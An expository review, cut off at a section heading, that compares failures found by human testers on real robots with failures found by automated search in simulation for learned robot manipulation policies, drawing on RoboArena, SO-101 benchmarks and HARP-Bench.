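# Failures Found by Human Testers and by Automated Search in Robot Manipulation Policies

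## What is compared: people testing real robots and programs searching for failures

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by robots, such as picking them up, moving, opening, folding or fitting them together. Factory robots traditionally repeat motions that engineers wrote for one fixed workplace. Many newer robots instead run a manipulation policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's own state and often an instruction into movements of the arm and gripper. Developers usually train the policy by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar commands from similar images.

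A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a manipulation policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, so it can take instructions in ordinary language. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) calls VLAs the most capable current manipulation policies but judges them well short of human reliability. A change in an object's shape or position, the lighting or the phrasing of the instruction can make them fail, sometimes in ways that no designer could foresee. Developers therefore have to run a policy to learn where it fails. Either people set up trials on a real robot and judge what happens, or a program searches, usually in simulation, for conditions that make the policy fail. It's an open question whether the two approaches find different kinds of failure.

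### What counts as a failure

A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from the starting scene to success, failure or timeout. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA, on ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting scenes each. They cut off any rollout that had not succeeded after 520 control steps. Within that limit, 51.6% of the 500 rollouts succeeded, and success rates by task ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book into a desk caddy. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a comparison of four policies on a two-armed robot, also counts safety stops as failures. "Failure" can therefore mean that the robot broke an object or that it ran out of time.

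An attempt can also time out long after success became unlikely. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from partway through their rollouts and let the policy continue from each one several times to estimate its chance of success. They define the point of no return as the earliest of these checks after which the estimate never again rises above 10%.

Someone has to decide what counts as success, and observers can disagree. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall three members of their group watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two judged the trial a failure and the third a success. They recommend writing a detailed success criterion and fixing it before the trials start.

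In simulation, a success checker, which is a rule or sometimes a model, usually labels each rollout as a success or failure automatically. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers of three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects. Forty of them credited an execution that did not fulfill the instruction, and 21 rejected one that did. One checker counted a computer mouse as being on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above, because the rule used the command to open the gripper and not the actual position of the fingers.

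### Four labels, one mug

A failure class is a group of failures that share a described cause or form. The form is easier to establish than the cause because it is visible on video. *TiPToP* (2026), which describes a robot system assembled from separate modules for vision, grasping and planning, traced all 55 failures in 173 trials to a particular module. It notes that this is difficult with an end-to-end policy, where one network does everything. Annotators of such policies rely on conventions instead. In the two-armed comparison, they classified each failed trial by the earliest error that led to the failure, so a crooked grasp followed by a wandering arm counts as a grasp error. A different convention would give different counts from the same videos.

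Take a robot with a mug, a bowl and a plate in front of it, and the instruction "put the mug on the plate".

In a semantic confusion, the robot misreads what is asked or which object is meant, so it may move competently but act on the wrong target. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term narrowly, for a robot that confuses objects. *FIT-MAC* (2026) reports a case that fits this definition. The instruction named the bowl next to the cookie box, but the vision-language model that selects targets chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the arm grasped that one. Touching the wrong object is not always a semantic confusion. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) separates a wrong choice, such as pressing a clearly marked 7 when the note asks for 3, from a targeting miss, where the choice was right but the aim was off.

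In an affordance error, the robot misjudges what an object allows, such as where to grip it or how it opens. For example, the robot reaches for the right mug but pinches the shallow edge of the rim and drops the mug while lifting it. In *AFFORD2ACT* (2025), a policy that works from marked contact points received wrong points for "pick up and stir" and drove the gripper into the spatula. Affordance errors can be hard to distinguish from plain inaccuracy. A robot that aims for the mug's handle and closes its gripper just beside it has chosen a sensible place to grip but missed. The two-armed comparison describes many such misses, some by less than a centimeter. Category lists often group both kinds of error under "grasp failure", so a count of grasp failures is at best an upper bound on the affordance errors among them.

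A recovery breakdown is a failure to resume the task after a slip, a missed grasp or an outside disturbance. The gripper closes on air next to the mug, rises, travels to the plate and opens over it, empty. The miss was an ordinary grasp error, and the breakdown is everything after it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, give a formal version. Let G(s, l) equal 1 when the state s of the scene satisfies the instruction l, and 0 otherwise. A recoverable failure state s_f then meets three conditions:

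- G(s_f, l) = 0, so the task is unfinished.
- Simply continuing the current course of action does not reach the goal.
- Some other sequence of actions leads from s_f to a final state s_T with G(s_T, l) = 1.

They grade these states by how much repair they need. If the mug hasn't moved, the robot only has to try again. If the mug has slid a little, the robot must adjust its next grasp. If the mug has tipped over, the robot must first set it upright. If a bottle has fallen across the plate, the robot must first move it, even though the bottle isn't part of the instruction.

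An edge case is a failure that occurs only in a small region of the conditions under test. For example, a policy picks up the mug almost everywhere on the table but fails when the handle points within a few degrees of one direction, or when the handle is two millimeters thicker than usual. The other three labels describe what the robot does, whereas "edge case" describes how rarely the conditions for the failure arise. Within that small region, the robot might drop the mug or pick up the bowl instead, so the same failure can be both a semantic confusion and an edge case. A study that sorts failures only by what the robot did doesn't show how narrow the conditions for each failure are.

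### How a person tests

In free-form testing, a person chooses the scene, the task or the disturbance without a fixed script. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a protocol for comparing two policies. The evaluator arranges the scene, which may include moving the robot, and places objects in front of it. The evaluator then writes an instruction and runs both policies, one after the other from closely matched starts, without knowing which is which. Each run lasts until the task is done or time runs out. Afterwards the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better, and explains why in free text.

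A tester interested in recovery disturbs the robot partway through a run. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a human hand moves a bottle along the shelf while the robot is reaching for it, and the robot has to reach for the same bottle in its new place. That test is scripted, but an improvising tester would do the same thing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) defines comparable disturbances in simulation, including a target that shifts during the approach and an object that blocks the receiving spot just before placement.

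Comparing OpenVLA with competing policies took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labor to reset scenes, run the policies and record results, according to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025).

### How a program searches

In automated search, a program repeatedly proposes test conditions, observes the outcome and uses it to choose the next conditions. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example, a search for object shapes that make a policy fail. Here is how that search would work on the mug.

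1. Someone fixes the search space, the set of conditions the program may vary. Here it is every plausible deformation θ of the mug's surface, which the program produces by shifting a few control points on it.
2. Someone fixes the objective. J(π, θ) is the measured performance of the policy π on the mug with deformation θ, and the program looks for the θ that makes J as small as possible.
3. The program proposes a population of candidate mugs by adding random shifts to some of the control points.
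4. The simulator runs rollouts on each candidate from many random starting positions, which gives an estimate of J.
5. The program keeps the candidates with the lowest J, copies them to form the next population, and returns to step 3.

The loop needs only the scores, with no access to the policy's internals. It can't find failures outside its search space, so a search over mug shapes on an otherwise empty table can't reveal that the policy mistakes bowls for mugs.

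Other searches use the same loop with a different goal. In falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes as a counterpart to proving a system safe, the program looks for a single starting state from which the robot violates a written specification. One such state is enough to show that the robot can violate the specification, so the search need not be exhaustive, but finding none does not prove that the robot always meets it. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure, which suits finding edge cases. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) picks the conditions expected to give the most information about how the policy performs across the whole space, so its program also tests conditions where the policy may do well.

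### Who proposes, where it runs, who judges

Every test involves three choices: who or what proposes the condition, where the rollout takes place, and who or what judges the outcome. "Human testing" usually means that people propose the conditions and judge the outcomes of rollouts on a real robot. "Automated search" usually means that a program proposes the conditions, the rollouts take place in a simulator, and a success checker judges the outcomes, so the two differ in all three choices at once.

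There are practical reasons to pair automated search with simulation and human testers with real robots. A search may need thousands of rollouts, which take much less time in simulation than on hardware. A simulator also provides the position of every object, so a rule can determine success without a person watching. On a real table, only camera images and sensor readings are available, but the person who arranged the objects is already there to judge the result.

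Real hardware introduces sensor noise, contact physics and control delays, as *X2Real* (2026) points out, and simulators reproduce these imperfectly. The resulting difference in a policy's behavior is called the sim-to-real gap. The choice of judge also matters. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behavior and found a consistent trade-off. Human judgments are closest to what the task means, but they take a lot of work to collect and are sometimes inconsistent. A rule takes little effort to apply and gives repeatable results, but it is only as good as its match with the task.

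Nothing forces the usual bundles, however, and several studies break them up.

| Study | Who proposes | Where it runs | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atreya and colleagues | evaluator at the robot | hardware | the same evaluator |
| Goel and colleagues | search program | simulation, with later checks on a real arm | performance measure from the simulator |
| Liao and colleagues | statistical model | hardware | graded performance score |
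| Zhou and colleagues | fixed set of tasks | hardware | trained image classifier |
| Rasouli and colleagues | fixed benchmark | simulation | eight robotics experts watching video |

People can judge tests run in simulation, and programs can also choose tests for real robots. Liao and colleagues collected 2,331 real rollouts on three tasks, varying object position, table height and camera viewpoint. With a limit of 100 trials, their selection method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random choice. Zhou and colleagues automated both judging the rollouts and resetting the scene, and their robots ran 500 rollouts a day with about three calls for human help.

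### The hypothesis

The common expectation is that people testing real robots mostly find semantic confusions, affordance errors and failures to recover from mistakes, while automated search mostly finds narrow edge cases involving geometry or force.

The argument for human testers is that they have common sense and see the whole scene. A person knows that mugs and bowls are easy to mix up and can put both on the table. They can also turn the mug upside down, nudge it while the robot is reaching for it, or notice that the robot swept a fork onto the floor on its way to the plate. An automated checker that reads only the mug's final position would not record the fallen fork. Rasouli and colleagues criticize the household benchmark they studied because its score does not reflect how the target objects reached their final state or what happened to everything else.

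The argument for automated search is that it can run more tests than people can and vary them with numerical precision. A program can thicken a handle by half a millimeter, run the policy from dozens of starting positions, and repeat this with the next shape. Human testers would not have the patience for this, and few would think to try it. Goel and colleagues argue that choosing by hand which parts of an object to deform risks missing "non-intuitive failure hypotheses".

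Both arguments are plausible, but they concern different parts of testing. Common sense comes from whoever proposes the tests, noticing the fork depends on who or what judges the results, and the volume of tests comes mostly from using a simulator. A difference in what the two methods find could therefore come from any of these three choices. It could also come from the search space. In *OGAM* (2026), the test cases were systematically generated instructions. When the instructions named the plate, OpenVLA started handling the bowl, as in a task it had trained on. The tests exposed this semantic confusion without a person having to improvise a scene.

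## RoboArena: people choosing their own tests at seven universities

For RoboArena, robotics researchers at seven universities improvised hundreds of tests on real robots. Atreya and colleagues built it to rank generalist policies, manipulation policies meant to handle many tasks in many places without retraining. They argue that a fixed list of tasks covers too little of what these policies should be able to do, so they let each evaluator choose what to test. The evaluators also wrote down why they preferred one policy to another. Their comments are a large record of what people notice when they test robots, although nobody collected them to study failures.

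### How an evaluation works

Every site used the same robot platform, DROID. It has a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, mounted on a movable table of adjustable height, with one camera on the wrist and at least one more facing the scene. The evaluator starts by asking a central server for two policies. The server picks a pair at random and returns only the network addresses of the computers that run them, which keeps the comparison blind.

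The evaluator then runs both policies on a task of their choice and records a progress score for each, a preference and a written reason. The progress score marks the furthest point a policy reached. Taken literally, this means a robot would keep its full score even if it dropped a cup into a basket and then knocked it out again. Evaluators choose the policy they prefer by whatever standard seems right to them.

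The evaluators chose varied tasks, asking the robots to uncap, unplug, find and dust things. Even when the robot stayed in the same room, they often changed the lighting, the camera position, the tablecloth and the objects.

The 2025 study covered seven policies, all the public ones its authors knew of that worked on DROID in new places. The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. After each one, they also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts. Under the protocol, evaluators give a written reason only for the original pair, so the comments cover at most 1,224 rollouts, or two in seven.

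The dataset has grown since. RoboArena's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists public releases from August 2025 and February 2026. A third followed in July 2026, with 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 rollouts according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a data vendor's catalogue entry. If that release includes the original study, the 3,271 later sessions added 6,499 rollouts, almost exactly two per session, as would be expected if evaluators had gone back to running only the assigned pair.

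### From preferences to a ranking

To rank the policies, Atreya and colleagues fit a statistical model to the preferences. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. The model therefore assumes that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks, numbered t. The probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is then

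p(A > B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)]

- θ_A is the overall ability of policy A.
- τₜ is the difficulty of the tasks in group t.
- ψ_A,ₜ is how much better or worse policy A does on group t than its overall ability would suggest.
- νₜ is the probability that a comparison belongs to group t.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The first σ term is the chance that A solves the task, and the bracket is the chance that B does not. If A solves 80% of the tasks in a group and B solves 50%, the group contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, weighted by νₜ.

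The ranking is of little use for studying failures. The fitting procedure forms the groups from the preferences without using the instructions, so one group could contain both coffee-machine parts and towels. The model also treats a preference for A as A succeeding and B failing, although evaluators sometimes preferred one of two successful rollouts.

RoboArena ranks policies well. Its ranking was closer to a reference ranking, based on average progress scores from all 4,284 rollouts, than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. That comparison somewhat favors RoboArena, because the reference ranking used the same tasks that the evaluators had chosen. Later benchmarks compare their results with RoboArena's. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts policies in broadly the same order, and Nvidia reports that results from its own simulated benchmark,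 RoboLab, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. But two tests can agree on which policy is better and still expose different failures. For example, a policy that mostly picks the wrong object could have the same success rate as one that mostly drops the right object.

### What the comments add to the scores

In 11% of the 612 comparisons (about 67), the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one policy when the scores were equal or preferred the policy with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues print seven comments from comparisons with equal scores, and some of the comments describe failures that the scores don't reflect.

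In one comparison, both policies finished a task that involved moving a mouse. One did it on the first try. The other seemed to let go of the mouse too early, then picked it up again and moved it further. A table of success rates would count both rollouts as successes, without showing that the second policy recovered from a slip.

In another, the evaluator apparently wanted the robot to push a cup. Both policies instead picked it up and put it down on the table. One then returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grabbing the cup. The evaluator preferred the first. A preference between the two policies can't show that both lifted the cup instead of pushing it, so that shared mistake appears only in the written comment.

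A third comment concerns a drawer that both policies closed most of the way. One went straight to the drawer, while the other, the evaluator wrote, "got distracted by the plastic food items halfway through" before returning to it. This looks like a brief semantic confusion, which could not be detected from the drawer's final position. The evaluator could see the detour but not its cause, so "distracted" is an interpretation.

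More detailed scoring can capture some of this. *RoboChallenge* (2025), another evaluation on real robots, divides each task into stages worth 10 points in total and deducts half a point for every retry. Under that rule, the policy that dropped the mouse would have scored lower.

A program can also separate failures that share a score. *SPECOLA* (2026) examined a simulated task in which a robot must stack three bowls and return to its starting position. The benchmark gave all six failures of the policy π0.5 15 points out of 100, because the robot had stacked two bowls each time. *SPECOLA*'s monitor computed how far each rollout was from meeting each of six requirements, such as the tilt of the bowls and the final position of the arms. One failed rollout met one requirement but missed another, a second did the reverse, and the other four missed both.

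So telling a clean success from a messy one doesn't require a person, but in both cases someone had to decide beforehand that retries or tilt mattered. The evaluator who saw a robot grab the same cup over and over didn't need a rule to notice the problem.

### The failures in the policy reports

Atreya and colleagues used language models to summarize the evaluators' hundreds of comments. A vision-language model sorted each rollout's task into one of 11 categories, such as "tool use", based on the instruction and the rollout's first images. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a report on each policy from these categories, the preferences and the comments. The paper includes the full report for π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest of the seven policies.

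Most of the report's examples are semantic confusions, affordance errors, recovery breakdowns or failures of precision, though the report does not use the first three terms.

| Type of failure | What π0-FAST-DROID did |
|---|---|
| Semantic | confused objects of similar color or shape, such as tape and a stapler; moved when told to "do absolutely nothing"; left out the folding in "place carrot then fold towel" |
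| Affordance | pushed or nudged a tool instead of taking a stable grip on it; failed to get hold of handles |
| Recovery | froze after a first failed attempt |
| Precision | misaligned a portafilter with a coffee grinder and small cubes with a stack; failed to keep an eraser in contact with a board |
| No clear fit | carried the right object to the goal but never let go of it |

Some of these failures could be classified differently. The robot that left out the folding had dropped the towel, so it may have had trouble gripping the towel rather than understanding the instruction. The failure to get hold of handles may be inaccuracy, which would belong under precision. "Weak tool use" covers at least two problems. Nudging a tool without gripping it suggests that the policy misjudges how to hold it, whereas letting an eraser lose contact with the board is a problem with force.

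The first three rows match the common expectation about which failures human testers find, but the precision row does not. Misaligned insertions and poor contact are failures of geometry and force, which automated search is expected to find. People found them by asking for tasks that need a close fit, including one for which someone had to put a portafilter and a coffee grinder in front of the robot.

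These failures are probably not edge cases, however. An edge case is a failure in a policy that succeeds under most nearby conditions, and Atreya and colleagues list precise alignment among the general weaknesses of the policies they tested. To find an edge case, an evaluator would have had to shift the grinder a few millimeters at a time and watch when the insertion began to fail, which the protocol doesn't ask for. RoboArena is therefore evidence that human testers find geometric and force-related failures, but it doesn't establish whether they find edge cases.

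The failures also varied with the policy. The policies are the most likely source of these differences, since every policy attempted every task on the same type of robot, with evaluators from the same group. Autoregressive policies, which produce movements piece by piece the way a language model produces text, followed instructions more precisely. Diffusion-based policies, which refine random noise into a movement, did well at sliding and wiping but often fell behind when the instruction was specific, for example about which object to knock over. Policies that round each movement to one of a fixed set of values were often inactive. A study of human testers that used only diffusion-based policies would probably have reported more semantic confusion than one that used only autoregressive policies. Likewise, if a human study and a search study tested different policies, their findings may differ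 because of the policies rather than the testing method.

### How reliable the reports are

Because the o3 model worked from text, it could not add a failure that the evaluator had left out of the comment. Evaluators who were explaining a preference had little reason to mention mistakes that both policies made. The evaluator who commented on the cup did mention a shared mistake, but the protocol did not require this.

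The prompt probably shaped the results too, and a different one could have led to a different list from the same comments. Its instruction to list common failures came with three examples (freezing mid-task, grabbing the wrong item and failing passive commands), and all three appear among the six common failures in the report on π0-FAST-DROID. It also included instructions to write separate sections on instruction following and on reasoning, with a suggestion to look at negated commands and typos. Readers can check that a given failure happened, because the prompt instructed o3 to cite specific evaluation sessions and the online version of the report links to the videos.

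Atreya and colleagues checked the task categories and the report's comparisons between policies, but they describe no check of the list of failures. The task categories agreed with a human expert's in 94.6% of 448 cases. For most categories, the actual win rates supported the report's claims about whether π0-FAST-DROID beat, matched or lost to other policies.

The biggest gap is that the paper gives no count for any failure class, and the prompt let o3 leave out numbers of episodes. "Frequent freezing" could mean 5% of rollouts or 40%. The report lists retrying as a strength, giving the example of a robot that missed a bowl, grasped again and finished placing a pineapple, and it also lists freezing after one failed attempt as a weakness. Both can be true of different rollouts, but without counts readers can't tell which is typical. The paper therefore can't show that human testers find *mostly*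 semantic, affordance and recovery failures. Showing that would require labels on individual failed trials, which other studies have collected.

### Comparing policies is different from trying to break them

RoboArena's evaluators had to decide which of two policies was better, which calls for different tests than looking for failures. A task that both policies fail is useful to someone looking for failures, but it does little to show which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can adjust their tasks to what current policies can do. This helps with ranking, but it would also steer evaluators away from tasks that no policy can do.

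RoboArena evaluators who see something odd don't have to follow it up. They submit their scores and may go on to something else. Someone trying to break the policy would run the drawer task again without the plastic food, then with the food closer to the drawer. The protocol also doesn't ask evaluators to disturb the robot, so the reports cover recovery only from the policies' own misses. A tester who pulled objects away mid-grasp might find recovery failures that are rare in RoboArena.

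*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 essay, describes the tasks that RoboArena's evaluators chose as largely pick and place. If so, the robots had many more chances to pick the wrong object than to misalign a portafilter. Even exact failure counts would therefore partly reflect which tasks the evaluators chose.

Atreya and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of this variety. Evaluators change many things at once between comparisons, so it's hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The report on π0-FAST-DROID describes worse performance in dim light and gives two examples, turning a cup right side up and putting yellow ducks in a mug. But turning a cup over may be hard in any light. Testing whether the dim light caused the worse performance would require repeating the same task with the lamp on and everything else unchanged. Atreya and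 colleagues recommend smaller, targeted tests for such questions.

### Incentives and age

RoboArena's evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have others test their own policy. The evaluators of one policy may therefore be the developers of a rival. Hiding the names of the policies makes it harder to favor one, but Atreya and colleagues did not study what happens when evaluators deliberately enter random preferences or misleading comments.

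In June 2026, Pertsch (2026), who helped lead the original study, reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that there was some evidence of manipulation over the preceding weeks. He said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark, but he named no team. According to the essay on leaderboards, some teams volunteered to assess policies but often didn't finish the evaluations they were assigned. This came a year after the original study and mainly affects the rankings, but selectively leaving evaluations unfinished can also remove failures from the record. Anyone searching the newer releases for failures should therefore check which sessions are complete.

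The 2025 reports also describe failures of policies that others have since overtaken. By June 2026, the top three policies on RoboArena were Spirit v1.6, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero, according to eWeek's *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking*. None of them was among the original seven policies. On Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, π0-FAST, the strongest model family in the 2025 study, ranked 18th of 21.

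The precision failures may have become outdated fastest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks policies across several benchmarks and found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the following three months, the leading policy's odds on those tasks, a measure of relative ability, rose 21-fold. Playground has an interest in the subject because it sells robot evaluations, but a change that large would alter what evaluators see. If today's best policies usually get the portafilter into the grinder, the remaining failures may depend on much narrower conditions, and an evaluator who tries the task once would probably miss them.

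## Counting wrong-object, grasping and recovery failures

RoboArena's reports mention robots that freeze after a missed grasp and robots that try again, but don't count how often each happens. Two studies from 2026 label individual failed trials. Both used the SO-101, a low-cost tabletop arm, and included π0.5, but one recorded mostly wrong targets and robots that never moved, while the other recorded mostly unstable grasps.

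### Choosing the wrong object

In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) tested whether VLAs can act on spatial descriptions, such as "the third object from the left". They trained five policies on 1,200 demonstrations of six tabletop tasks and ran 2,892 rollouts. MolmoAct2, π0.5 and a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 with a frozen language model ran 900 rollouts each. The other two, VLA-0 and a fully retrained GR00T N1.7, ran only 192 between them and succeeded in 25.

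The benchmark compares familiar and unfamiliar pairings of a description with an object. For example, the training data included instructions about an upside-down striped cup. It also included demonstrations of moving an upside-down white cup, but their instructions called it only "a white cup". In the unfamiliar test, the robot has to pick the upside-down white cup when an upright white cup is also present.

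MolmoAct2's success rate fell from 73.3% on familiar pairings to 52.0% on unfamiliar ones. The rate for π0.5 fell from 68.3% to 40.7%, and the rate for GR00T fell from 67.5% to 44.3%. Each policy completed 120 familiar and 300 unfamiliar rollouts.

A control experiment suggests movement was not the main problem. Tien-Smith and colleagues repeated 120 of the unfamiliar scenes with instructions that asked for the same motion without the spatial description, such as "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl". MolmoAct2's success rose from 60.8% to 89.2%, π0.5's from 45.0% to 83.3% and GR00T's from 41.7% to 81.7%. For each policy, the simpler instructions removed about 70% of the failures. Part of that gain may come from training, which included such direct instructions for every object.

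The evaluator noted what the robot did in each failed rollout and what appeared to cause the failure. Tien-Smith and colleagues later sorted these notes into nine failure modes, assigning each failure to the one mode they judged most directly responsible.

| Failure mode | What the robot did | Closest failure class |
|---|---|---|
| No action | never started to move toward the task | unclear |
| Wrong object | went for an object of the wrong kind, or another wrong target | semantic confusion |
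| Right category, wrong instance | took a white cup, but the upright one | semantic confusion |
| Grasp failure | reached the right object but couldn't get or keep a grip | affordance error or inaccuracy |
| Incorrect spatial outcome | handled the right object but left the wrong arrangement or number | semantic confusion or inaccuracy |
| Premature release or drop | let go before reaching the goal | affordance error or inaccuracy |
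| Unable to release | reached the goal but didn't open the gripper enough | unclear |
| Control drift | wandered off course with no earlier mistake about the target | inaccuracy |
| Timeout | started something relevant but didn't finish | unclear, possibly recovery |

Each task had its own typical failure. The next table combines the three policies that completed the evaluation.

| Task | Failures on familiar pairings | Failures on unfamiliar pairings | Main mode on unfamiliar pairings |
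|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a given number of objects in the bowl | 25 of 60 | 150 of 150 | no action (148) |
| Pick by position in a row | 34 of 60 | 79 of 150 | wrong object (74) |
| Pick by state, such as open or upside-down | 9 of 60 | 77 of 150 | right category, wrong instance (75) |
| Place one object relative to another | 17 of 60 | 50 of 150 | incorrect spatial outcome (at least 32) |
| Pick by relation, such as closest to the pen | 17 of 60 | 71 of 150 | charted without counts |
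| Pick the largest or smallest | 7 of 60 | 62 of 150 | charted without counts |

Of the 489 failures on unfamiliar pairings, at least 149 (30%) involved the wrong target, and in at least 148 (30%) the robot did nothing. Grasp failures, drops, drift and timeouts together make up at most 160 (33%), even if every failure without a published count belongs to one of them. For the 109 failures on familiar pairings, the paper shows the shares of the nine modes only in a chart, and some of the bars represent very few failures.

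"No action" is hard to classify because the label records only that the robot stood still. With direct instructions, the three policies completed 55% to 80% of the counting trials, so they could make the movements. They almost never started when given the unfamiliar counting instructions, which suggests a problem with understanding what the instruction required. Each policy also had 40 trials in which the instruction asked for a position or state that no object in the scene had. The policies should have stayed still in these trials, but all three moved every time.

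None of the nine modes describes a failure to recover. A robot that misses the cup and continues the task without it might be counted as a "grasp failure". Recovery failures may therefore have been common in these trials without appearing in the counts.

### The same arm, a different picture

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials, 20 for each combination of four policies and four tasks. The tasks were moving a pen, putting a pink block on a plate and removing the others, packing snacks into a box, and inserting a pen into a holder. Three of the policies were VLAs, and the fourth, ACT, learns by imitation alone, without pretraining on images and text.

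They divide failures into a semantic level and an execution level. The semantic level consists of "state mismatch", in which the robot acts as if the situation were different from what it is. The execution-level rate is the average of the rates for unstable grasps and for repetitive movements that make no progress. They leave out imprecise alignment, which affected 17 of the 181 failed trials.

| Policy | Successful trials | Semantic-level share of failures | Execution-level share of failures | Recoveries |
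|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 98% | 93% | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 70% | 94% | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 62% | 100% | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 46% | 91% | 8 of 26 (31%) |

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure, but their numbers support this less clearly than it seems. According to their method section, each failed trial received one primary label, but ACT's four percentages add to 300%, so its failed trials must have carried three labels on average. The two levels therefore overlap heavily, and the table can't show which problem came first or mattered more.

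The word "semantic" is also misleading here. Yu and Qiu's example of state mismatch is a robot that tries to carry an object after failing to grasp it, but that robot may have identified the right object. By the definitions used so far, its failure is a recovery breakdown. So is at least some of what they call repetition, such as repeatedly reaching for the same pen and missing. Repetition appeared in 171 of the 181 failed trials and state mismatch in 130. Recovery breakdowns may therefore be the most common failure in the study, but they are split between the semantic and execution categories.

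The recovery rates measure this more directly, but the samples are small. Across all four policies, the robots recovered in 19 of 127 opportunities. Nearly half of these opportunities came from the packing task, where a robot has more chances to slip because it must grasp several objects in a row. It's unclear what counted as an opportunity. The paper defines it as any failure event, yet it lists only 31 opportunities for ACT and 50 failed trials with unstable grasps.

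The two studies used the same arm, human evaluators and a shared base policy, but they reported very different failures, probably in large part because their tasks differed. Tien-Smith and colleagues wanted to isolate spatial understanding, so they used objects and motions that the robot had practiced and put easily confused objects side by side. Yu and Qiu designed their tasks around execution. Each of their tasks had a single instruction, so a policy trained on that task could do well while largely ignoring the words. The training data and the labels also differed. We can't infer from either count what human testers find in general, because the researchers in both studies chose in advance which weakness to look for.

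### A person in the way

In both SO-101 studies, the robots had only their own mistakes to recover from. Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, placed a simulated person next to a simulated robot. Their 37 tasks fall into four groups:

- The person's behavior shows what the robot should do, for example by holding out an object.
- The person does part of the job, and the robot has to do the rest.
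- The person picks up an object that the robot is about to grasp, inspects it and puts it back.
- The person works on something unrelated nearby.

A script controls the person. In the interruption tasks, the script responds to the gripper's position, so the person reaches in just as the robot is about to act.

Four learned policies attempted each task 100 times and succeeded in 6% to 19% of rollouts overall. A hand-written controller that knew the position of every object and what the person was doing succeeded in 99%, so almost all the tasks were feasible.

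Zhou, Zong and colleagues attribute 60–66% of the learned policies' failures to "manipulation/recovery" and 22–27% to collisions with the person. A third category, "intent", covers choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue. If these three categories include every failure, intent accounts for between 7% and 18%.

The largest category combines failures to handle an object with failures to resume after the person has changed something. The paper doesn't separate the two, so the category doesn't show how common recovery failures are. Many of these failures were probably ordinary manipulation failures, because the learned policies still failed in 69% to 91% of their rollouts when the person worked nearby without changing anything in the task.

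The collision figure also needs some caution, because the breakdown apparently covers a different set of rollouts from the overall results. Any rollout with a collision counts as a failure. ACT hit the person in 10.2% of its rollouts and failed in about 90%, so collisions can account for at most about 11% of its failures, which is half the lower end of the stated range.

Comparing two of the task groups isolates the effect of the interruption better, because they contain the same ten tasks, once with a person working nearby and once with a person who interrupts. The interruption cut success from 31% to 9% for π0, from 18% to 9% for ACT, from 13% to 6% for Diffusion Policy (another imitation-learning policy), and from 9% to 3% for SmolVLA. A second hand-written controller, which received no information about the person's actions, fell from 97% to 0% because it couldn't adapt when the person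 took away an object it was about to grasp.

All of these results come from simulation. On a real xArm, Zhou, Zong and colleagues tested only ACT, and only on variants of one task, clearing objects into a bin. A real person followed the same outline of events as the simulated one, but not with the same exact timing. The policy trained without people succeeded in 12 of 30 trials when working alone, 4 of 30 when the person did part of the job, and none of 30 when the person interrupted. Training on simulated rollouts with a person raised successes to 10 of 30 when the person did part of the job, but the policy still failed every trial when the person interrupted. The paper reports only success rates for these trials, so it doesn't give the shares of recovery failures and collisions on the real robot.

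### Changing the scene by script

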